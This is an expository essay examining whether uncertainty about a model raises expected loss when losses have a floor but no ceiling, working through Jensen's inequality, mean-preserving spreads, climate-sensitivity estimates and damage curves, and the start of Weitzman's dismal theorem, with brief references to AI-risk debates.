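# Does model uncertainty raise expected loss when losses are bounded below but unbounded above?

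## What the argument claims and when it is valid

Model uncertainty is doubt about which model, or which argument, describes a problem correctly. It weighs most heavily on estimates of large and unfamiliar risks, such as severe climate change, accidents in physics experiments, ruinous insurance claims and harm from advanced AI, because nobody has a long record of past cases against which to check a model. Many people who write about such risks have argued that anyone who becomes less sure of a model should expect more harm as a result. They point to an asymmetry: harm cannot fall below nothing, but it can exceed any figure the model gives. In steps, the reasoning runs:

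1. A loss has a floor. The best case is no harm at all, which counts as zero.
2. A loss has no ceiling.
3. So an error in the model can make the loss larger by any amount, but smaller by no more than the original estimate.
4. So anyone who becomes less sure of the model should expect a larger loss.

The argument became common in the debate over climate change, where opponents of emission cuts had cited doubts about the models as a reason to wait. Michael Tobis (2008), in *Uncertainty does not call for inaction*, compared this to driving more recklessly because the road is dark and foggy. He argued that the less confidence one has in climate science, the less it constrains the severe outcomes, and the more weight those outcomes deserve. The economist Tyler Cowen had made the point in 2006 with the line "Variance is our enemy", which Bryan Caplan (2009) quotes in *When Is Uncertainty an Argument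 for Inaction?*. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky stated it more generally in *The Inescapable Implication of Uncertainty* (2012), writing that greater uncertainty "translates into greater expected loss". Norman, Read and colleagues (2015), in *Climate models and precautionary measures*, asked what the correct policy would be if nobody had any reliable models.

The argument has even wider scope when applied to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to incomplete knowledge of the systems. Developers build them by fitting free variables to data, so they have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic and can't be sure that it will behave elsewhere as it does in the laboratory. The paper predicts that this ignorance will last as long as developers keep building AI the same way. If the argument's four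 steps were valid as they stand, every model's estimate of harm from AI would be too low.

The argument is not valid as it stands. Step 3 covers only what can happen, but expected loss also depends on how probable each outcome is and how much loss it brings. Careful versions of the argument add another premise. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) states its result only for the case in which the function from warming to damage is convex, meaning that it bends upward. *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) argues that science can rule out negative values of climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) but cannot rule out high values in the same way. It also assumes a convex cost curve, however, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that convexity.

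### Loss, expected loss and convexity

A loss here is a number that measures how bad an outcome is relative to a stated reference point, with zero as the best case. The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. With a 70% chance of no loss, a 20% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 12, although the most likely loss is zero. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, similarly uses "risk" to mean the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified period.

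The loss L(x) usually depends on an uncertain quantity x, such as the amount of warming or the number of machines that fail. Doubt about x may come from parameter uncertainty, where one trusts the form of the model and is unsure only of the numbers that go into it, or from model uncertainty, where the form itself is in doubt. In both cases, the question is how the average of L(x) over the possible values of x compares with L at the average x.

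The answer depends on how L curves. A function is convex if its slope never falls as x grows, as with x², and concave if its slope never rises. A straight line is both.

Suppose that L is convex, and that x equals a with probability 1 − p and b with probability p, where a is less than b and neither probability is zero. The mean of x is m = (1 − p)a + pb, which lies between a and b. Since the slope never falls, the average slope from a to m is no greater than the average slope from m to b:

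(L(m) − L(a)) / (m − a) ≤ (L(b) − L(m)) / (b − m)

The distance m − a equals p(b − a), and the distance b − m equals (1 − p)(b − a). Substituting these and multiplying both sides by p(1 − p)(b − a) gives

(1 − p)(L(m) − L(a)) ≤ p(L(b) − L(m))

and collecting the terms in L(m) on the left gives

L(m) ≤ (1 − p)L(a) + pL(b).

The left side is the loss at the average value of x, and the right side is the average loss. This is the two-point case of Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, the same steps give the reverse inequality, and for a straight line the two sides are equal.

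The general theorem comes from Jensen (1906), *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes*. Jensen used the case p = ½ to define a convex function, then applied the definition repeatedly to get the inequality for four points, eight points, and any power of two. For other numbers of points, he added copies of their average until the total was a power of two. He reached unequal weights by repeating points and then taking a limit, and a further limit extended the result to integrals, and so to continuous distributions. His proof requires the function to be convex and continuous on an interval. It doesn't require the loss to have a lower bound, and it also works for a loss that can never exceed 1.

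In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) call the gap between the two sides the convexity bias. They measure it as a model's output averaged over its uncertain parameter, minus the output at the parameter's average value. When uncertainty is small, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of L times the variance of x (the average squared distance from the mean). A nearly straight loss curve therefore makes uncertainty nearly irrelevant to expected loss, however high the curve eventually rises.

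### Mean-preserving spreads

Economists mostly define an increase in uncertainty as a mean-preserving spread, following Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970). In its simplest form, a mean-preserving spread moves some probability from the centre of a distribution out to both sides while keeping the mean the same. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a series of such moves is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero whatever value the original quantity takes. It is also equivalent to a change that no risk-averse person, meaning someone with a concave utility function, would welcome.

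A mean-preserving spread adds zero-mean noise to each value of x. By Jensen's inequality, this noise cannot lower the average of a convex loss at any starting value, so it cannot lower the average over all of them. Rothschild and Stiglitz also proved the converse, which they stated for concave utility functions. With the signs changed, their full result is that a loss function is convex over the range in doubt if and only if no mean-preserving spread within that range lowers expected loss. If a smooth loss curve bends upward in some places and downward in others, some spreads raise expected loss and others lower it.

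Rothschild and Stiglitz worked with quantities between 0 and 1, so their central theorem about increasing risk concerns quantities bounded both below and above. They remarked that extending it to the whole line raised convergence problems of little economic interest. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing Risk: I. A Definition – Comment*, corrected an error in how one lemma constructed the spreads, without changing any of the conclusions. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gave a more direct proof of part of the theorem.

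A larger variance does not guarantee a larger expected loss, even when the loss is convex and the mean stays the same. Suppose x is 3 with probability 4/5 and 8 with probability 1/5, which gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. If x is instead 1 or 7 with equal probability, the mean is still 4 but the variance rises to 9. Suppose the loss is zero when x is at most 7 and x − 7 above that. The expected loss then falls from 0.2 to zero, because x no longer exceeds 7.

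### Why a floor and no ceiling are not enough

Take a quantity that is certainly 4, and let doubt enter so that it is equally likely to be 0 or 8. The mean stays at 4. Here is what happens to three losses, each of which has its floor at zero and grows without limit:

| Loss | Expected loss when x is certainly 4 | Expected loss when x is 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 16 | (0 + 64) / 2 = 32 |
| x | 4 | (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 |
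| √x | 2 | (0 + 2.83) / 2 = 1.41 |

The same uncertainty doubles the first expected loss, leaves the second unchanged, and reduces the last by almost a third. One of Jensen's examples covers all three cases. For positive x, the function xᵖ is convex when p is greater than 1, linear when p is 1, and concave when p is between 0 and 1.

The loss √x also goes to infinity, but slowly. Moving from 4 up to 8 adds 0.83 to the loss, whereas moving from 4 down to 0 removes 2. A longer tail weakens the argument further. If x is 4,000 with probability one in a thousand and zero otherwise, the expected value of x is still 4 and that of x² is 16,000, but that of √x drops to about 0.06. Some real losses behave this way. For example, the cost of fencing off a square of contaminated land grows with the square root of its area, so someone who knew the average area but little else would overestimate the expected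 cost by treating that average as certain.

A convex function on the whole real line has no upper bound unless it is constant, but a function with no upper bound need not be convex. Suppose a convex function takes different values at two points. If it is higher at the right-hand point, the line through the two points slopes upward. Because the slope of a convex function never falls as we move right, the function stays on or above that line everywhere to the right of both points, and the line rises without limit. If the function is higher at the left-hand point, the same reasoning applies going left. This may be why convexity and the lack of an upper bound are so easy to confuse.

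The relation fails over a shorter range, where a convex function can be bounded above. For example, 1/(1 + x) is convex for x ≥ 0 and never exceeds 1. The loss x² also never exceeds 1 when x is a share between 0 and 1, but replacing a known value of ½ with an even chance of 0 or 1 raises the expected loss from ¼ to ½.

### When the floor creates the convexity

In a better version of the argument, the floor itself makes the loss convex. Suppose that x can be positive or negative but only positive values do harm, so that the loss is max(0, x). This function is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Its slope increases from 0 to 1 at zero and never decreases, so the function is convex even though each of its two pieces is straight.

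Consider a sea wall. Let x be the height of the water relative to the top of the wall, and let damage be proportional to the depth of water that comes over. If the water is certain to stop exactly at the top, there is no damage. If x instead follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the town stays dry half the time, and the overflow averages about 0.8σ the other half. The average overflow across all cases is therefore σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so doubling σ doubles the expected loss. This result does not require a fat tail or an accelerating damage curve.

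The argument is good when the uncertainty about x spans both sides of the floor, but the effect shrinks quickly elsewhere. If the mean of x is one standard deviation above zero, the floor adds only 0.083σ to the expected loss, and at three standard deviations it adds less than 0.0004σ. The corner where the curve becomes flat must also lie inside the range of values that x can take. The square root also has a floor at zero, but x itself stops there, so the curve has no flat section below zero and the floor does not make it bend upward.

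Rothschild and Stiglitz recover their definition of a spread using only functions with a single corner, max(y − x, 0), where the corner y can be any point. If two distributions have the same mean, one is a mean-preserving spread of the other exactly when its expected shortfall below y, the mean of max(y − x, 0), is at least as large for every y.

A ceiling on the loss has the opposite effect. Suppose the loss equals x up to a maximum of 10. If x is known to be 10, the expected loss is 10. If x is instead equally likely to be 6 or 14, the expected loss falls to 8, because the loss at 14 is still only 10.

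### Averaging over models

So far the doubt has been about a number x. Doubt about whole models calls for one more rule, which follows from the definition of an average:

E[L] = Σ P(model) E[L | model]

Here E[L] is the overall expected loss, P(model) is the probability assigned to a model, and E[L | model] is the expected loss if that model is right. E[L] is the sum of P(model) × E[L | model] over the candidate models.

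Suppose a model gives an expected loss of 10, and its author comes to think that a rival model is equally credible. The expected loss rises to 25 if the rival gives 40, and falls to 7 if it gives 4. If the author instead replaces the original model with two equally probable models that give 1 and 19, the expected loss is still 10, although the author has much more doubt than before. Doubt among models doesn't change the expected loss if the models' average expected loss equals the original estimate.

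Model uncertainty raises expected loss only if the higher estimates are probable enough to outweigh the lower ones. If losses can't fall below zero, a rival to a model that gives 10 can be at most 10 lower but a thousand higher. Yet if a model that gives 1,010 has probability 1 in 101 and a model that gives zero has the remaining probability, the average is still exactly 10. Raising the estimate requires a reason to give the higher model more weight than that, and the lack of an upper bound on losses isn't such a reason. Estimates very close to zero, like those for the Large Hadron Collider, are a special case because almost any rival gives a higher figure.

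Caplan noticed that the two sides in the climate debate were averaging over different things. One side uses "uncertainty" to mean doubt that a problem exists at all, which gives weight to a model with no loss and lowers the average. For example, someone who is only 50% sure that a car's transmission is broken has less reason to replace it than someone who is certain. Cowen uses the word to mean variance around the problem's expected severity, and Caplan accepts this as a valid argument for action. He concedes slightly too much, because if severity is the loss itself, variance around a given expected severity does not change the expected loss. Cowen's conclusion needs either a loss that is convex in whatever is uncertain or a decision-maker who dislikes risk for its own sake.

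The argument's validity depends on whether the spread is applied to the warming or to its cost. In *The costs of uncertainty* (2012), James Annan defended the convex form of the climate argument, in which the average cost of slightly more and slightly less warming exceeds the cost of the warming in between. A critic writing as Nullius in Verba objected that the mean and standard deviation of a cost distribution can vary independently. That is true, but Annan applied the spread to the warming. If the cost curve is convex, a mean-preserving spread of the warming cannot lower the mean cost.

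The averaging rule poses a problem for Lewandowsky and colleagues' argument about disagreement among experts. They imagine a population of experts who each assign a probability to warming passing some threshold, and they widen the standard deviation of those probabilities from 0.062 to 0.163 while keeping the mean at 0.2. High probabilities then become more common among the experts, and Lewandowsky and colleagues count this as a greater likelihood of greater risk. But if crossing the threshold does a fixed amount of harm, the expected loss is that amount times the probability of crossing. Because this is linear in the probability, averaging over the experts gives the same expected loss whenever their mean probability is 0.2. Their disagreement would matter under a different rule, in which someone prepares for the worst of the candidate models instead of their average, as an insurer might.

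Both sides of the argument about AI can misuse doubt in this way. In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a LessWrong forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), an optimist named Bob tells a pessimist named Alice that her predictions don't allow for enough uncertainty. The post argues that Alice may have allowed for it and remained nearly as pessimistic, and that Bob should offer concrete reasons for hope. The same reply applies to a pessimist who cites only doubt. Often the dispute is over how much weight to give each model. In an exchange about *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one side maintains that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and the other replies that the prior for any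 single decade is far below 1%. They disagree about P(model), and the bounds on losses cannot settle that disagreement.

### What one holds fixed

The averaging rule compares the new expected loss with "the original estimate", which could be a mean, a median (the value with half the probability on each side) or a mode (the single most likely value). The three are equal for a symmetric distribution with one peak but differ for a lopsided one. Whether expected loss rises as uncertainty grows can then depend on which of them is held fixed.

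The lognormal distribution shows this. A loss L is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, so L = exp(μ + σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ measures the uncertainty. The loss has a floor at zero and no ceiling. Z is below zero half the time, so the median of L is exp(μ) for any σ. The mean of L is exp(μ) times the mean of exp(σZ), which is the integral of exp(σz − z²/2)/√(2π) over all z. The exponent equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The second term, with the factor 1/√(2π), gives a normal density centred on σ, which integrates to 1, so the mean of exp(σZ) is exp(σ²/2). The mean loss is therefore exp(μ + σ²/2), the formula that Lewandowsky and colleagues use in their simulations.

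Uncertainty raises the expected loss by a factor of exp(σ²/2) if the median is held fixed. If the mean is held fixed instead, the expected loss stays the same, because it is the mean, and the median must fall.

| σ | Mean loss if the median stays at 1 | Median loss if the mean stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 0.01 |

Fixing the mode has an even stronger effect, because the mean is then exp(3σ²/2) times the mode, or about 4.5 times when σ is 1. Lewandowsky and colleagues did not fix the mode of climate sensitivity because the mean would have risen along with the spread, mixing the effect of greater uncertainty with the effect of a higher average. They fixed the mean instead, so that any increase in expected loss came from convexity.

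Tobis made the other choice, apparently without remarking on it. He supposed that climate sensitivity was uncertain by a factor of ten instead of a factor of two, so that the range of 1.5 to 6°C became 0.3 to 30°C, with the two ends about equally probable. The geometric mean of the two ends is 3°C in both ranges, but their ordinary average rises from 3.75°C to 15.15°C. Most of the alarm in the example comes from this fourfold rise in average warming, before any damage curve is applied. Equal chances of halving and doubling a figure also raise its average. A figure of 100 becomes 50 or 200, which average 125, so one reader was wrong to reply that such errors cancel. The ordinary average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, which *Jensen inequality*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, derives from the convexity of minus the logarithm.

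Jensen's inequality also explains why expected loss grows at a fixed median, this time on a logarithmic scale. The loss exp(y) is convex in its logarithm y, and fixing the median of a lognormal loss fixes the mean of y. Someone who thinks in factors ("right to within a factor of ten") has in effect put a mean-preserving spread on the logarithm of x. The expected value of a loss proportional to x then rises with uncertainty, even though the loss is linear in x. The same is true of a loss proportional to √x, because with x = exp(y) the square root is exp(y/2), which is also convex in y.

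Which summary to hold fixed depends on where the first estimate came from. An engineer who sets every input at its middle value and runs a model once may well have produced something close to a median. If the errors multiply, properly accounting for them will raise the expected loss above that figure. An insurer who starts from the average claim over many good and bad years has estimated a mean. That mean already includes the bad years, so adding a margin to the expected loss because bad years are possible would count them twice.

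## Climate sensitivity and a convex damage curve

The argument from uncertainty requires a convex loss, and climate economics comes closest to supplying one. Nearly all economic models of climate change assume that damages accelerate as the planet warms. The amount of warming has also long been uncertain. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out that a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013.

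### A mean of 3°C and a growing spread

Lewandowsky and colleagues supposed that carbon dioxide doubles from its preindustrial level, so that the eventual warming equals the climate sensitivity. They drew 10,000 values from each of four lognormal distributions, all with a mean of 3°C but with standard deviations ranging from 0.5 to 2.5°C. The share of values above 5°C rose from 0.06% in the narrowest distribution to 14.5% in the widest. They set damage equal to the square of the warming, T², in arbitrary units, and the mean damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83.

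One can check these results without a simulation. The variance of T is the mean of T² minus the square of the mean, so the expected damage is exactly mean² + variance.

| Standard deviation (°C) | Most likely value (°C) | Chance below 2°C | Chance above 5°C | Expected T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 0.9% | 0.08% | 9.25 |
| 1.0 | 2.56 | 13.9% | 4.1% | 10.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 26.7% | 9.4% | 11.25 |
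| 2.5 | 1.36 | 42.3% | 14.3% | 15.25 |

The simulated 14.83 is below 15.25 because that sample happened to have a mean of 2.98 and a standard deviation of 2.44, and 2.98² + 2.44² = 14.83.

With a T² curve, expected damage depends only on the mean and standard deviation of T, not on the shape of the tail. An even chance of 0.5°C or 5.5°C has the same mean of 3°C and standard deviation of 2.5°C, so it also gives an expected damage of 15.25. Lewandowsky and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty raises expected damage even when the distribution is symmetrical.

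The last row of the table gives a 42% chance of staying below 2°C, a level that many policymakers treat as safe. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn against finding this reassuring. Under the lognormal, values below 2°C contribute only 5% of the expected damage, while values above 5°C, which have a one-in-seven chance, contribute 65%.

If Lewandowsky and colleagues had fixed the most likely value instead of the mean, the effect would have been much larger. With the peak of their widest distribution held at 3°C and the spread in its logarithm unchanged, the mean becomes 6.6°C and the expected T² becomes 74. More than half of the increase in expected T² comes from the higher average warming. Holding the mean fixed, however, lowers the most likely value to 1.36°C, which is below the 1.5°C they cite as the lower bound on the evidence. Their widest distribution therefore illustrates the theorem but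 poorly describes what climate scientists believed.

The result about 5°C also depends on the threshold. Going from the narrowest to the widest of Lewandowsky's distributions raises the chance of exceeding any threshold above about 3.2°C, but lowers it for any threshold below that. This contradicts his claim, in a 2012 post on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that a cutoff could go anywhere, above or below the mean, without changing the implications. The chance of exceeding 2°C, for example, falls from 99% to 58%. If all the harm came from crossing 2°C, the extra uncertainty would cut the expected loss by about two fifths. A loss that jumps at a threshold and is flat on either side isn't convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee that more uncertainty raises the expected loss.

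Lewandowsky and colleagues use sea walls as an example that needs no assumption about the cost curve. If planners expect the sea to rise by 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.36 m, they must raise the walls by about 1 m to keep floods as rare as they are now. The calculation uses the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme sea levels, in which each extra centimetre of sea level multiplies the expected number of floods over a given wall by the same factor. This expected number is therefore proportional to exp(x/λ), where x is the rise and λ is a constant for the site, so the convexity is in the number of floods rather than their cost. If x is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(x/λ) is exp(m/λ + σ²/(2λ²)). To offset this, the wall must rise by m + σ²/(2λ), which is about 1 m when λ is 0.13 m.

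### Experts who disagree

Under the averaging rule, the overall probability is 0.2 whenever the experts' estimates average 0.2, however much they disagree. Lewandowsky and colleagues model the experts' estimates with a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. In their most divided group, about 13% of experts see more than a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold, compared with under 1% of the most united group. The two groups still have the same average because about 19% of the divided experts see less than a 5% chance, compared with almost none of the united group.

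Lewandowsky and colleagues also applied the method to a survey of climate experts that Morgan and Keith published in 1995. One expert had given a very low estimate of sensitivity with great confidence. When Lewandowsky and colleagues replaced randomly chosen other experts with copies of this one, their measure of the likelihood of an intolerable risk rose in most cases. But this expert gave severe warming almost no chance, so the copies should on average lower the group's mean probability of it. Because the measure usually rose instead, it tracks disagreement among the experts rather than expected loss.

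Disagreement can raise expected damage if it concerns the sensitivity itself. Suppose two equally credible experts expect 2°C and 4°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Averaging their distributions gives a mean of 3°C and a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 1 from the difference between their estimates. Expected T² is then 10.25, compared with 9.25 if both had expected 3°C. So Lewandowsky and colleagues could have reached their conclusion by calculating how disagreement changes expected damage under the convex curve, instead of how it changes the probability of crossing a threshold.

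### Critics and replies

In 2012, the climate scientist Judith Curry presented Lewandowsky's claims on her blog alongside a long critique by the writer Ben Pile and asked her readers which was stronger. She did not offer a counter-argument of her own there.

Uncertainty can raise expected loss without affecting events, because expected loss concerns what one should plan for. Pile's main complaint was that uncertainty has no bearing on events. On this view, not knowing how a die will land doesn't change how it lands, so the risk must be the same however sure anyone is. But suppose a player must pay the square of each number rolled. The average roll is 3.5, whose square is 12.25, but the average payment is 91/6, or about 15.2. A player who sets aside 12.25 for each roll will run out of money. James Annan, replying to a similar objection in the comments on *The costs of uncertainty*, granted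 that the argument treats probability as a degree of belief, and noted that almost every real decision relies on such probabilities.

Pile's objection to the wording was stronger. Lewandowsky had written that things are "more likely to be worse, rather than better, than expected". In the widest of the four distributions, sensitivity has a 77% chance of exceeding its most likely value but only a 36% chance of exceeding its mean. The claim is therefore true of the mode but false of the mean, which Lewandowsky held fixed. Expected damage rises because bad surprises add more damage than good ones avoid, even though bad surprises are less common.

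Pile also called the argument a disguised precautionary principle, the rule that possible harm justifies action even without proof. Annan replied that it was ordinary cost averaging. In his example, based on the economist William Nordhaus's model, warming of T°C costs 0.284T² per cent of GDP. The average cost is 2.6% if warming is certain to be 3°C, 2.8% if it is equally likely to be 2 or 4°C, and 5.1% if it is equally likely to be 0 or 6°C. Such a calculation can still favour not cutting emissions if the cuts cost more than the damage they avoid.

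One of Annan's commenters asked what would happen if some warming were beneficial, and proposed a cost of 0.284T(T − 10). This is convex, but it has its minimum at 5°C, where warming brings a gain of 7.1%. Annan correctly answered that uncertainty would still do harm. An even chance of 3 or 7°C, instead of a certain 5°C, reduces the gain to about 6%. Convexity means that uncertainty raises the expected cost, but it doesn't determine whether warming is harmful overall.

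A harder objection comes from Roe and Bauman, who argued in 2012 that a planet with high sensitivity takes longer to reach its final temperature, so the worst damages lie far in the future and economists discount them heavily. Lewandowsky and colleagues reply that a more sensitive climate passes any given temperature earlier, so its discounted damages are larger at any discount rate. This shows that discounted damage rises with sensitivity, but the argument holds only if it rises at an increasing rate. To support this further condition, they rely on earlier modelling in which the damage curve stayed convex at every discount rate.

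Warming by a given date may grow more slowly than sensitivity does. If warming in 2100 grew with the square root of sensitivity, damage proportional to T² in 2100 would be a straight line in sensitivity, and uncertainty about sensitivity would add nothing to expected damage. The IPCC's figures give some support for slower growth. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, quote its 90% range for equilibrium sensitivity as 2 to 5°C, a factor of 2.5. The range for the transient response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after growing by 1% a year, is 1.2 to 2.4°C, a factor of 2.

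Another commenter on Annan's post, Geoff Chambers, asked what real situation could leave someone surer of the mean than of everything else. The theorem holds the mean fixed only to isolate the effect of the spread, which doesn't require anyone to be sure of the mean. But Chambers had noticed a gap between the theorem and its use, because new evidence usually changes the mean and the spread together.

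### When good news is bad news

Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser studied a case of this kind in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (2015). In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C, left the top unchanged, and gave no best estimate. Freeman and colleagues asked whether this apparently good news should reduce society's willingness to pay, meaning the share of today's consumption worth giving up to prevent the damage.

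They assume that warming of T degrees destroys a share 1 − exp(−βT²) of consumption, where β sets the severity, and that utility is logarithmic, so each halving of consumption lowers wellbeing by the same amount. The loss of wellbeing is then minus the logarithm of the share that remains, or βT². Its expected value is β(mean² + variance), where the mean and variance are those of T, so expected loss rises even when the mean falls if the variance rises by more than mean² falls.

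To illustrate, they replaced each IPCC statement with a short list of possible values:

| Sensitivity (°C) | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.75 | Middle value | 4.75 | 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0% | 7% | 10% | 66% at 3.00 | 13% | 4% |
| 2013 | 4% | 13% | 10% | 56% at 3.25 | 13% | 4% |

Expected T² rises from 10.88 to 11.00, so willingness to pay goes up, even though the mean falls from 3.12 to 3.08°C and the chances of the two highest values don't change.

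The increase is only about 1%, and it comes entirely from Freeman and colleagues raising the middle value from 3.00 to 3.25°C. They started with 3.32°C, which kept the mean unchanged, and then lowered it slightly. They calculate that the news is bad only if the middle value exceeds about 3.22°C. If it stays at 3°C, the mean falls to 2.94°C, the expected T² falls to 10.13, and the news is good. The IPCC withdrew its best estimate without replacing it with a higher one, so we can't tell from its announcement which version is right.

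Wagner and Zeckhauser reach the same result by fitting a lognormal distribution to each range. Willingness to pay rises from 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP with the wider range. The choice of distribution matters here too. If each range holds 66% of the probability, with the rest divided equally above and below, lowering the bottom from 2 to 1.5°C reduces the mean from about 3.3 to 3.1°C but raises the chance of exceeding 6°C from about 5% to 7%. The upper tail grows because widening a lognormal curve downward also widens it upward, but evidence that makes low values plausible again need not make high values more likely.

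Wagner and Zeckhauser use the same reasoning as Freeman and colleagues to judge that the narrower 2007 range for climate sensitivity was probably good news, even though it excluded the most hopeful values. Their example counts against a criticism from the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, which cited the work of Freeman and colleagues as an extreme case of researchers treating every finding as a reason to worry more.

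Freeman and colleagues also give conditions under which uncertainty lowers willingness to pay. In one set of simulations, economic growth and warming tend to be high together, so the worst warming occurs when people are richest. If the correlation between growth and warming exceeds about 0.4, and the planner also gives little weight to losses among the rich, more uncertainty about temperature weakens the case for paying now.

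### Damages that level off

A T² curve eventually gives damages greater than total consumption. The curve 1 − exp(−βT²) avoids this by levelling off at total loss, so it must turn from convex to concave. It turns at T = 1/√(2β), where the loss is 1 − exp(−½), or 39% of consumption, whatever the value of β. Freeman and colleagues use β = 0.006585, which puts the turn at 8.7°C.

| Warming | Expected share of consumption lost | Expected loss of wellbeing (logarithmic utility) |
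|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 5.8% | 0.059 |
| 1 or 5°C, equally likely | 7.9% | 0.086 |
| 12°C for certain | 61.3% | 0.948 |
| 8 or 16°C, equally likely | 57.9% | 1.054 |

Around 3°C, uncertainty raises the expected loss of both consumption and wellbeing. Around 12°C, it lowers the expected loss of consumption, because going from 12 to 16°C destroys less consumption than going from 8 to 12°C. It still raises the expected loss of wellbeing, because under logarithmic utility, losing half of what remains is as bad as losing half of the original amount, so the harm doesn't level off when consumption does.

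Freeman and colleagues turn this into a general condition. The result still holds when the damage curve is somewhat concave, provided the planner is risk-averse enough to offset the concavity. For their curve, logarithmic utility or any stronger risk aversion is enough at every temperature. The condition fails above 8.7°C for a planner who cares only about average consumption. The same is true for a planner who counts total ruin as a finite loss, because wellbeing then has a lower limit and must level off as it nears that limit.

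### The range and the damage curve in 2026

Rovang's *Climate Sensitivity* gives the best estimate in the IPCC's current assessment, from 2021, as 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. A lognormal distribution with that 90% range has a mean of about 3.3°C and a standard deviation of 0.93°C. Under a T² damage curve, uncertainty then adds only 8% to the damage at the mean, compared with 69% in the widest distribution of Lewandowsky and colleagues. The 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, on which the IPCC drew, allowed for a slightly heavier tail. The Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* summarises it as up to an 18% chance of exceeding 4.5°C and no more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5.7°C. With a lognormal distribution that matches both limits, uncertainty adds 11%.

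The central estimate matters much more than the spread. Boardman and colleagues describe an active dispute in which one line of evidence points to about 2.2°C, while James Hansen and colleagues argued for 4.5°C in a 2025 paper. Rovang places most of the serious disagreement between 3 and 4°C. Going from 3 to 4°C raises T² by 78%, so objecting that the central estimate is too high is a far stronger criticism than disputing the effect of the spread.

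Economists are also revising the damage curve. According to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a 2026 review by Future Earth and two other scientific bodies found that the economic damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide could be up to four times earlier estimates. If the whole T² curve were four times as high, uncertainty would add four times as much to expected damage, but the percentage increase would be the same.

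If the damage curve levels off, raising damages also makes it turn concave at a lower temperature. Quadrupling β halves the temperature at which the curve of Freeman and colleagues becomes concave, from 8.7 to 4.4°C, which is inside the IPCC's 90% range for sensitivity. With the higher β, an even chance of 3 or 7°C of warming would destroy 46.8% of consumption on average, slightly less than the 48.2% lost if warming were certain to be 5°C. Warming this century will probably stay below 4.4°C. According to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), the highest of the new standard scenarios reaches 3.3°C by 2100, down from 4.6°C in the previous set.

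## Weitzman's dismal theorem and infinite expected loss

With a T² damage curve, uncertainty about warming raises expected damage by a finite percentage. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) found a case in which uncertainty makes the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. The expected loss can be infinite only if losses have no ceiling, but the lack of a ceiling isn't enough on its own. Losses in Weitzman's model never have a ceiling, yet the expected loss is finite if the spread of outcomes is known, and becomes infinite only when the spread has to be estimated from data.

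### The price of a sure future unit

Weitzman measures wellbeing by U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption after climate damage and η is a positive number called relative risk aversion. (When η = 1, U(C) = log C instead.) Because η is constant, people are equally willing to gamble a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. Marginal utility, the wellbeing that a little extra consumption adds, is C^(−η). With η = 2, it quadruples when consumption halves, and it grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

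Let today's consumption be 1, and let Y be the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now. Y = 0 means no change, and Y = −2.3 means a fall to a tenth. If β is the weight on future wellbeing relative to present wellbeing, a small extra unit in the future adds βC^(−η), or β exp(−ηY), while a unit today adds 1. The price worth paying today for each sure future unit is therefore

P = β E[exp(−ηY)].

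Weitzman uses this price as his main index of what uncertainty about the future costs.

Suppose first that Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then exp(−ηY) is lognormal, and the formula for a lognormal mean gives

P = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

Here are some values for η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 1, which puts median future consumption at 2.7 times today's:

| Spread s | Price P |
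|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 403 |
| 3 | 8.9 million |

The price rises steeply but stays finite, even though Y can take any negative value. As y becomes more negative, the normal density shrinks like exp(−y²/(2s²)), which eventually falls faster than exp(−ηy) grows.

### Estimating the spread from data

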